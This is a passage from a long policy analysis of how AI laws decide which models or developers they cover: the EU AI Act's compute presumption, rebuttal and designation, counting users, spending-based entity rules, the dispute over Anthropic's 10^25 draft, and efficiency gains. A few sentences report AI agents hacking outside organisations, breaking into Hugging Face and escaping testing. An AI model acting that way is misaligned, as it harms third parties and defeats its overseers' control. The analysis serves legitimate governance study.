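Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Exceeding the threshold of 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model has them. A model trained with less compute is therefore also legally covered if it is as capable as the most advanced models, and its developer must notify the Commission without waiting for a decision.

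The Act sets no date for comparing a model with the "most advanced" ones. Heim and Koessler infer that the phrase refers to a group of models that changes over time, since legislators who wanted a fixed standard would have named a date. The European Commission agrees, and its published answers refer to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". A model trained with 1.2×10^25 operations was near the frontier in early 2024. A year later, xAI had used more than eight times as much compute to train Grok 3, so the earlier model's developer would have a much stronger case that the model was no longer among the most advanced.

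A standard that rises with the most advanced models works less well for dangers that don't shrink as other models improve. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, that ability is just as dangerous after better models appear. The Commission could still keep such a model under the systemic-risk rules, because the developer has to show that it presents no systemic risks, which is harder than showing that it has fallen behind. But the Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, so the developer could plausibly reply that a model that has fallen behind no longer has those capabilities and therefore presents no systemic risk.

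#### Rebuttal

The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the procedure as it stood in July 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. The Commission's guidelines call for evidence about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the arguments are not well enough supported, the Commission must reject them and the model stays classified as presenting systemic risks.

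A successful rebuttal exempts a model despite its compute, as an "all of" rule would, but the burden of proof is different. Under an ordinary "all of" rule, the regulator would have to show that a large model was capable before the duties applied, whereas in the EU the developer has to show that it isn't. A poor or inconclusive test therefore leaves the model covered. This gives a developer that wants an exemption a reason to test thoroughly, or at least to produce evidence that will withstand scrutiny. The developer still has a reason to make the model look weak, so the Commission needs to check the tests.

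#### Designation

Below the threshold, the Commission carries the burden. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality and size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities
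- its impact on the EU market through its reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

The annex does not weight these criteria. The parameter and data criteria add little to what compute already captures, so the capability and reach criteria provide most of the useful information. The European Commission says in preliminary guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

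Designation is also limited by the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which sits outside Article 51. The definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, requires "significant generality" and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A model must meet both conditions before the "any of" list applies, so a narrow model that is expert at attacking software and poor at everything else might be impossible to designate. The research exclusion raises a similar problem. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

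Nobody yet knows how well rebuttal and designation work. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. No list, designation or accepted rebuttal was publicly known by early December 2026. The Commission gained its power to enforce these rules only on 2 August, so the lack of public cases may reflect a slow start more than a flaw in the design.

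### Counting users

The reach criteria would cover models that are widely used but not especially capable. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, propose a way to measure reach. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position. Their main concern is bias. A chatbot that slants its answers on a political question may barely affect one user, but could shift public opinion if millions of people rely on it. They think harm from reach is almost certainly happening already, though they expect it to be less severe than harm from frontier capabilities.

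The proposal defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Someone who types a prompt counts, but someone who reads an AI-written article does not, because otherwise every internet user would count toward the reach of every major model. Companies that offer a model would report how many users sent it more than a set number of requests each month. For services without registration, they would count IP addresses instead.

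Users are harder to count when they reach a model through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model. One API customer may run an app with a million users. Röttger and colleagues propose that the app's operator report how many users it has, and they accept that some people will be counted more than once. They reject downloads and social-media mentions as substitutes because neither shows how many people use a model. They also reject surveys because people often don't know which model they are using.

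The proposal has two thresholds, both based on numbers of users. A company would start reporting once it had thousands of users, which might cover hundreds of companies. The Commission would treat a model's reach as a relevant factor only at a much higher number, probably in the millions. Reporting would start several months before the Commission set either threshold, because there is little public data to base them on.

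Counting each model's users separately would let a service avoid a threshold by splitting its users among several versions. If the higher threshold were 2 million users, a service with 6 million could assign them evenly to four versions of its model and report 1.5 million for each. Drafters could prevent this by requiring services to add up the users of all versions that come from the same pre-training run.

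It is less clear that reach belongs in this part of the Act. One recital supports including it, but the Act's definition of systemic risk ties that risk to high-impact capabilities, which a popular but mediocre model lacks. Some of the duties also suit such a model badly, since protecting its weights from theft does nothing about political bias. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a criterion based only on reach could dilute the Act's focus on frontier risks. Reach also can't serve as a first filter, because nobody knows before a model's release how many users it will have.

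### Four models under the rules

Four hypothetical general-purpose models on the EU market show how the combinations differ. Suppose the compute threshold is 10^25 operations and the capability test measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws.

- The large, weak model took 3×10^25 operations, mostly on poor data, and fails the test.
- The small, strong model took 2×10^24 operations and passes.
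- The derivative starts from an open-weight model of 2×10^25 operations that fails the test. Another company fine-tunes it with 10^22 operations on examples of attacks, and it passes.
- The large, strong model took 2×10^26 operations and passes.

| Model | Any of | All of | Compute first, then tests | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and weak | Covered | Not covered | Tested, then free of further duties | Covered unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
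| Small and strong | Covered | Not covered | Never tested | Covered if it matches the most advanced models or the Commission designates it |
| Fine-tuned derivative | Covered | Covered only if the base model's compute counts | Tested only if the base model's compute counts | Base model covered, but the second company is not treated as its provider |
| Large and strong | Covered | Covered | Tested, then subject to full duties | Covered |

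The rules agree only on the large, strong model. For the derivative, the outcome under two of them depends on whether the base model's compute is added to the compute used for fine-tuning. The EU has a different difficulty, because the fine-tuning took 0.05 per cent of the base model's compute, far below the one-third at which the Commission treats a company as the provider of a modified model.

The "any of" rule works best for the small, strong model, but only if somebody tests that model. If every small developer has to run the test, the compute filter no longer saves anyone any work. If none has to, the regulator must find the dangerous models itself, from incident reports, public benchmarks or tips from researchers.

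Drafters could add a lower tier by requiring a short standard test for models trained with more than 10^24 operations and full testing above 10^25. This would catch small, strong models without involving every hobbyist. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a similar 2024 proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have required registration and benchmarks for models trained with less compute, and a safety plan and permit for those trained with more.

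Some specialised models would fall outside any practical tier. The same article describes how people repurposed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours, it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover a great many developers. They leave part of this problem to other laws, which is reasonable only if those laws exist.

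### Cost, discretion and legal certainty

Developers object that a combined rule makes them pay both to count their training compute and to test their models' capabilities. Counting is cheap, and the compute threshold exempts most small developers from the expensive tests. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, so a $350,000 evaluation would add 5 per cent. This reply to the objection weakens as computing gets cheaper. When the same run costs $3.5 million, the evaluation will add 10 per cent, and many more developers will be able to afford a run of that size. The regulator's costs will also rise with the number of developers, because it has to check their tests and consider their rebuttals.

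The Commission's discretion is a more serious worry. Because the seven criteria are unweighted, the Commission could find some basis for designating almost any popular model, and companies would struggle to predict its decisions. Article 52 gives developers some protection by letting them ask for reconsideration after six months, if they offer objective, detailed and new reasons. That is a long wait if the original decision was wrong. The Commission could keep its discretion and still be more predictable if it published its reasons for each designation and the weight it gave each criterion.

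Officials could also fail to use their discretion at all, which would in practice reduce an "any of" rule to a compute threshold. A power to designate small, dangerous models closes a gap only if someone looks for them, and a regulator with few staff may find it easier to process notifications from companies plainly above the threshold.

Lawyers complain that the boundary is unclear. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* notes that the Commission has given no exhaustive method for determining whether a model poses systemic risk. Supporters of a combined rule can reply that compute gives most developers a firm starting point, and that a developer above the threshold of 10^25 operations can comply while it argues for an exception. But a developer below the threshold whose model may match the most advanced ones still has to judge for itself whether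 the model has high-impact capabilities. A mistake could now bring a fine of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The uncertainty would largely disappear if models below the compute threshold faced the extra duties only after the Commission designated them, with time to comply. However, a capable small model could stay on the market without those duties until the Commission noticed it. Drafters could limit this delay by requiring developers of models below the threshold to report any test result above a published score, which would alert the Commission without making developers decide their own legal status.

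## The case for regulating the developer instead of the model

Combined rules still start from a model, so someone has to decide which model to measure and what went into it. Under entity-based regulation, once a developer meets some test, such as spending a set amount on AI research, the law applies to all its models, including those it never releases. The developer could not avoid its duties by distilling a large model into a small one or by moving compute from training to inference.

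*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, makes the fullest case for this approach. Ball co-wrote it before joining the White House's science and technology office. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep some rules on particular models and uses, but they want the developer's characteristics to determine whether the law applies.

### What a company-wide rule adds

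American regulators approve drugs one at a time, partly because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Many banking rules apply to the whole bank and depend on its size, because a failure in the bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. A developer keeps changing its models after release while attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate them, so safety depends on continuous monitoring.

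They also point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A rule that applied to OpenAI as a company would have covered o1-mini without anyone having to measure the model.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government could steal a secret training method, or an employee could sabotage the systems that keep a company's models under control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a developer with two models. One is a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge about biological weapons, and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. Each might look acceptable when tested separately, but the developer could run them together.

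A company-wide rule also avoids arguments over when a modified model becomes a new one. The developer would report at fixed intervals on any major new capability in the models it trains, stores or deploys, and again whenever it made a decision likely to increase capability greatly. Anthropic (2026) proposed something similar in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. Every six months, a developer would publish a risk report on all the models it offers to outsiders, plus any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. The reports would cover the distilled student model that SB 53 leaves without a transparency report.

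Most of these benefits come from the duties a law imposes, not from the test that decides which companies it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could cover any company that has trained one model above 10^26 operations and then regulate the whole company. They call this a sensible intermediate step, though it would keep some of the problems of counting compute.

### Counting money

Their preferred test is spending. Under their sample clause, a company is a "covered frontier developer" if it spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development last year or plans to this year. Only spending on broadly capable models counts, so a company that makes drug-discovery software could spend any amount on it without being covered.

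A developer can leave work out of one model's compute count more easily than out of the company's total spending. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could game a count that stops at the final training run or ignores discarded versions of a model. The company still pays for the uncounted work, so its annual spending includes that work, along with the cost of training a teacher model if the same company trained it.

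However, $1 billion is a high threshold. At the 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a company could spend $140 million on a run of 2×10^26 operations and $800 million on other research and still fall outside the clause. The threshold also depends on recent spending. If a company spent $2 billion in 2025 and $300 million in each of the next two years, it would no longer be covered in 2027, even though it was still running the models it had built. The FRONTIER Act handles this better by totaling spending over three years.

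Revenue is easier to check, since most large companies have audited accounts. A revenue threshold also spares young companies, which is why the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz recommends one in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*. SB 53's $500 million test, which includes affiliates' revenue, exempts most start-ups from the law's heavier duties. But a company's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its research is.

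Under the revenue-only tests in the Great American AI Act draft, a laboratory with plenty of capital and no sales could have trained frontier models without any duties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post from the Canary Institute, calls this gap the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, the founder of Safe Superintelligence. The post puts the company's value at $32 billion. The FRONTIER Act removed the revenue floor from its lowest tier, so such a laboratory would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The act also counts development spending regardless of how the company accounts for it.

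The loophole is only partly closed, although the post describes it as fixed. Both higher tiers still require revenue as well as spending. A laboratory that spent $3 billion a year and sold nothing would not have to publish a safety framework or undergo annual audits, because those requirements start at $50 million in revenue. Drafters could close the rest of the loophole by requiring either revenue or spending instead of both.

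Michigan's House Bill 4668 also bases coverage on spending. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, finds much more agreement on what developers should do than on what the law should govern.

### Limiting the compute a company uses for research

A company that crosses a revenue or spending threshold can keep growing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, has proposed caps on what a company can do with its computers. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) offer four options for slowing the development of more capable AI. They call the proposals tentative and say they spent "the better part of a week" on them.

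The simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to run models for outside customers. A longer-lasting version would require perhaps 70 per cent of compute to go to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for private research and training.

Companies would have a reason to label ordinary research as safety work, so Lifland and colleagues would make them publish all the code and results from the 25 per cent, with limited exceptions. An auditor would then not have to judge whether an experiment was really about safety. A company that used this share to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors, although sharing them could still push the whole industry forward.

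The rule resembles the naval treaties' limits on total tonnage. A company could use its 5 per cent for one big training run or hundreds of experiments, just as a navy could divide its total among a few large ships or many small ones. The regulator would not need to classify each model or decide which stage of training an operation belonged to.

The naval totals were fixed amounts, though, while this limit is a share of a company's chips. A company with 100,000 chips of the 2023 type could use 5,000 for private work, and a run of 10^26 operations would take 580 days instead of the 29 it would take on all of them. If the company grew to a million chips, it could use 50,000, and the same run would take 58 days. Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares, but a fixed ceiling on research compute would be closer to the naval treaties.

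A navy needed years to build a cruiser and could not turn it into a submarine, but a company can switch chips from customers to research almost at once, so an occasional count would prove little. The proposal relies on outside auditors with extensive access inside the company, which the naval powers never accepted. Research also produces better methods, which make every later operation more useful. A company that stayed within its 5 per cent limit could therefore keep speeding up, though more slowly than without the limit.

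Drafters would need to define an outside customer carefully. Otherwise, a developer could sell most of its computing to a friendly company that used the models to continue the same AI research. The third option would partly address this by letting companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months.

The fourth option would cap the risk itself, for example at a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best rule if regulators could carry it out well. But a company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a cumulative risk of about 11 per cent, and assessors' estimates could easily differ by more than the limit itself.

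### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic's June framework combines a compute threshold with tests of the developer's size. It would cover a developer only if it met both of these conditions:

- it develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

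The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies this would cover. The list should probably include Amazon and Microsoft, which also train large models.

The argument became public after Politico published a confidential draft bill on 16 October that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, described the bill as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

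David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the draft the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he conceded some of its ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that leading models now take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He argued that smaller developers would have to pay for safeguards meant for much more advanced systems, and that rich laboratories could absorb the cost more easily.

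Sacks is right that 10^25 operations no longer cost much, perhaps $3.5 million at current prices. Fixed costs also favour large companies. Compliance costs of $5 million a year would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.01 per cent for one earning $50 billion. In August, Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", by which he meant that Anthropic was using fear of AI to obtain rules that only it could easily follow (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

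Anthropic answers the charge about start-ups by pointing to the second condition, $500 million in annual revenue. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". In 2025, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* had already called for an exemption based on revenue or research spending.

Anthropic argues for the lower compute threshold because 10^26 operations leaves out too many models. When it endorsed SB 53, it warned that some powerful models might fall below that threshold. It now adds that dangerous models may take less compute to train over time, and that a capability threshold might eventually be needed. A dangerous model remains dangerous even if a competitor has trained one with a hundred times more compute.

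If the bill keeps the second condition, Sacks's warning is wrong about nearly all of today's start-ups. His claim about what happens "eventually" is more plausible, because a start-up with $60 million in AI revenue that doubled every year would pass $500 million in just over three years, and the framework adjusts the figure only for inflation. A successful company that builds products on someone else's open model could also be covered if the law counted the base model's compute as the company's own. The framework proposes that a government agency review the criteria every year, which would help only if the agency could raise the figures in time.

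But Anthropic's proposal does less about strong models than its argument suggests. A start-up with a dangerous model trained on 3×10^25 operations would meet the first condition, on compute, but not the second, on spending. The lower compute threshold would probably bring in few extra companies, because few that spend $1 billion a year on AI research are likely to have a largest model between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. It would mainly extend duties to smaller models, such as successors to o1-mini, from companies already covered.

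For some start-ups, the proposal could impose fewer duties than existing law. A company with $30 million in revenue and a model trained on 2×10^26 operations already has to publish transparency reports in California. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If the draft also used the framework's two conditions, this company would lose its state duties without taking on federal ones.

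Safety advocates disliked the draft for reasons almost opposite to Sacks's. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. These provisions would make coverage less burdensome, which weakens Sacks's point about costs, but coverage would also protect the public less. Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

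Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability appeals to anyone worried about evasion because a company that causes harm can be liable whatever its size or training compute. But victims can usually sue only after the harm, and a start-up with $50 million in assets could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster.

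### Four difficult developers

Four hypothetical developers illustrate what each test would cover. A small firm has $30 million in revenue, spends $200 million a year on AI research, and has trained a strong model with 2×10^26 operations. A spin-off has no revenue, spends $900 million a year, and has trained a model with 5×10^26 operations. Its former parent keeps a 20 per cent stake. A state laboratory has no revenue, spends $3 billion a year, and has trained a model with 10^27 operations. A large company earns $50 billion and spends $2 billion a year on AI research, but its best model is weak and took only 6×10^24 operations to train.

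| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | Sample $1 billion clause | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm, strong model | Basic duties | Basic duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| Spin-off | Basic duties, or full duties if the parent counts as an affiliate | Basic duties, unless the law combines its finances with the parent's | Not covered, unless the law combines their spending | Not covered, unless the law combines their finances |
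| State laboratory | Basic duties, if the law binds it | Basic duties, if the law binds it | Covered, if the law binds it | Covered, if the law binds it |
| Large company, weak models | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

The small firm is the hardest case for entity-based regulation. Both tests that require large sums of money miss it, and all four tests would miss it if it had used 3×10^25 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate once dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer. They suggest separate rules for the firms behind the leaders, but doubt that the number of such firms would stay manageable for long. They more confidently recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure in that situation.

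A company could try to evade a $1 billion threshold by dividing $1.8 billion of research evenly between two subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to identify such arrangements, for example with banking law's tests of common control. They expect a sham to be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. But their sample clause refers only to "an individual or entity", so drafters would need to add affiliates, as California did.

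A genuine spin-off is harder to regulate, because a 20 per cent stake may not amount to control and the new company may have good commercial reasons to exist. Drafters could combine two companies' spending when one gives the other its model weights or unpublished training methods. The FRONTIER Act's requirement that larger developers disclose their owners would help regulators find these connections, but this spin-off would not have to register because it has no revenue.

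Spending tests work well for a state laboratory as long as its budget shows what it uses. If a government lets the laboratory use a national supercomputer for free, the cost may appear in another agency's accounts. A statute could value that computing at market prices. It should also name public bodies expressly, since American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government. None of this would cover a foreign government's laboratory that kept its models in its own country.

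The sample clause unnecessarily covers the large company with weak models, but reporting that it had found no dangerous capabilities would be a small burden. The AI Futures Project's limits would do much more harm in this case. If they applied to every large AI company, this one could use only 5 per cent of its compute to catch up, and the companies already ahead would keep their lead. Regulators could exempt companies whose best models were far behind the frontier, but they would then have to test those models.

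## Does training compute still track capability?

Most of the proposals, including Anthropic's framework for regulating developers, rely on training compute at some point. They assume that a model trained with more compute will usually be more capable. Sara Hooker, who then ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, disputed this in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) and expected fixed thresholds to fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her main claim, that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

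Hooker pointed to techniques that improve a model without adding to its training compute, such as using more inference compute on each answer or letting a finished model look up documents before it replies. Because researchers keep finding such techniques, a training-compute threshold that separates strong models from weak ones this year may not do so next year.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect measure, but they need it only as a rough filter to pick out models for capability testing. They also see promise in effective compute, which adjusts for better methods. The filter can flag many harmless models, because each mistake leads only to an unnecessary test. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, because it might go untested. Capable models trained with little compute are therefore the main challenge to their position.

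### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some of them far fewer. The models below that figure included some that had advanced the frontier. He credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

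Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, made a bolder claim the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations on any one training run, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) recounts. Such a developer would still depend heavily on compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

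The disclosure widens a gap in SB 53. A new frontier Claude model, like a distilled model, would not need a transparency report if it took less than 10^26 operations to train.

McCandlish did not give totals for individual models or a full counting method. "Most" could include many small models that nobody expected to cross the threshold, so the important part of his statement is that some of the models were at the frontier. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that he later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. The reported clarification does not address synthetic data or distillation. The European Commission's method, which counts private synthetic data, might put some of these models above 10^26.

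Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from outside the companies, replied in the thread that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26. He had put the original Opus 4 models at 3×10^26. To fit the new information, he lowered his guess for their active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion, and for training tokens per parameter from 120 to 60. The 6 × N × D rule then gives:

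- before: 6 × (6.5×10^11) × (7.8×10^13) ≈ 3.0×10^26
- after: 6 × (4.5×10^11) × (2.7×10^13) ≈ 7.3×10^25

These adjustments cut the estimate by a factor of four. Nesov chose them to fit McCandlish's statement, so they don't confirm it, but they show how wrong a careful outside estimate can be.

Anthropic also has an interest here, since it wants Congress to set the threshold at 10^25. McCandlish said the lower figure would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He also argued that relying on 10^26 had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site, outside regulation. But he acknowledged that he doesn't know how much compute other developers use.

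### How quickly an ability gets cheaper

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran experiments to measure gains in training efficiency. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 operations, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two effects multiply, the total reduction is a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year.

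Other estimates are higher. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, attributes to Epoch AI an estimate that efficiency doubles every 6 to 12 months, which is a gain of two to four times a year. The time it takes for the compute requirement to fall tenfold is

t = ln 10 / ln r

where r is the yearly gain. At threefold a year, t is 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1 years. An ability that needed 10^26 operations would then need only 10^25.

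| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed in December 2026 for an ability that needed 10^26 in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 3.6 years | 1.4×10^25 |
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 1.2×10^25 |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.3×10^24 |
| 4 times | 1.7 years | 1.4×10^24 |

The last column starts from the month President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 figure. No model had yet used that much compute, so the column describes a level of capability that nobody had built. Even at the slowest rate, the compute needed to reach that level is now about a seventh of the American threshold. If the requirement falls threefold a year, cutting the threshold to 10^25 would offset only 2.1 of the 3.1 years of progress since the order.

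These rates may not hold for training runs of every size. Patel and Han's largest runs were ten million times smaller than the American threshold, and they used public methods, not the companies' secret ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little for small runs and much more for large ones. In his made-up example, one design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Small experiments could therefore understate the gains at the frontier.

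The same effect could make very small models less likely to undermine a threshold. If an improvement works only in large runs, a developer might use it to cut a run from 10^26 operations to 3×10^25, but a developer with 10^23 operations would gain little from it. The compute needed for a dangerous ability might then fall quickly at first and more slowly later. A single yearly rate cannot describe this pattern, so regulators would need to measure efficiency gains at several sizes of training run.

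If McCandlish is right, some frontier models are already below the 10^26 threshold, and a good argument for keeping it fixed no longer works for them. The argument was that, even as the compute needed for a given ability fell, frontier developers could combine better methods with larger runs. The best models would then stay above 10^26, and the law would miss only abilities that were no longer new. Poleg's chart *Frontier training compute*, which draws on Epoch AI's database up to August 2026, supports part of this argument by showing that the largest runs are still growing exponentially.

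### Gains that come after pre-training

Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, measured before reinforcement learning begins. In late 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published this figure for several generations of their models. The loss doesn't reflect anything done after pretraining, so comparing it with the finished model's abilities gives an idea of how much the later stages contribute.

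The scores below use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Each company measured its own models' loss differently, so losses are comparable only within a company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 127 | 机器之心 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 142.5 | 机器之心 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 | 机器之心 |
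| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0.876 | 137 | 机器之心 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 130 | 机器之心 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 132.9 | 机器之心 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 140.5 | 机器之心 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The gain is larger than the 16.4-point gap between Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and the strongest model Anthropic was using internally in November.

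These figures weaken the case for Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pre-training compute. If GPT-4o and o3 used similar amounts of pre-training compute, as their losses suggest, a law based on that proposal would treat them alike. Cumulative counting would help only to the extent that reinforcement learning added to the total. If it added 20 per cent, for example, a model pre-trained with 7×10^25 operations would reach 8.4×10^25, still below the American threshold despite a large gain in ability.

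Progress across the industry also sped up as developers adopted these methods. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the past two years as over the two before, with the acceleration beginning in April 2024. Within a few months, developers were using more reinforcement learning, using more compute on each answer and building models that write out their reasoning, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

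One of Epoch AI's tests showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Researchers also disagree about how much of the recent progress comes from extra inference compute. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* rejects the idea that developers are making progress mainly by spending more and more on each answer. If that is right, much of the gain comes from better models.

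Pre-training still matters, though. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, but a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), calculates that OpenAI's pre-training loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

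Compute may explain part of this jump. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research along with more compute. The curve might also exaggerate the change, since OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code. METR found no matching acceleration in capability scores, so a faster fall in loss doesn't reliably mean a faster rise in capability.

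Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that companies set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss reflects improvements in data and algorithms, which a count of operations does not, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts. But a limit on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan adds that a developer could make the loss look worse, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, and that this would cost almost nothing because customers pay for the finished model. Operations are harder to hide because somebody has to supply the chips and electricity.

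The compute a whole company uses for research may be a better guide to progress than the size of any one run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling research compute while labour stays the same would make software progress 37 per cent faster, even if no single run got bigger. That figure depends on assumed exponents, but Tadepalli says the main conclusion does not depend on the specific equation. That conclusion supports limits like the AI Futures Project's, which apply to all the compute a company uses for research.

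### A line that catches more models every year

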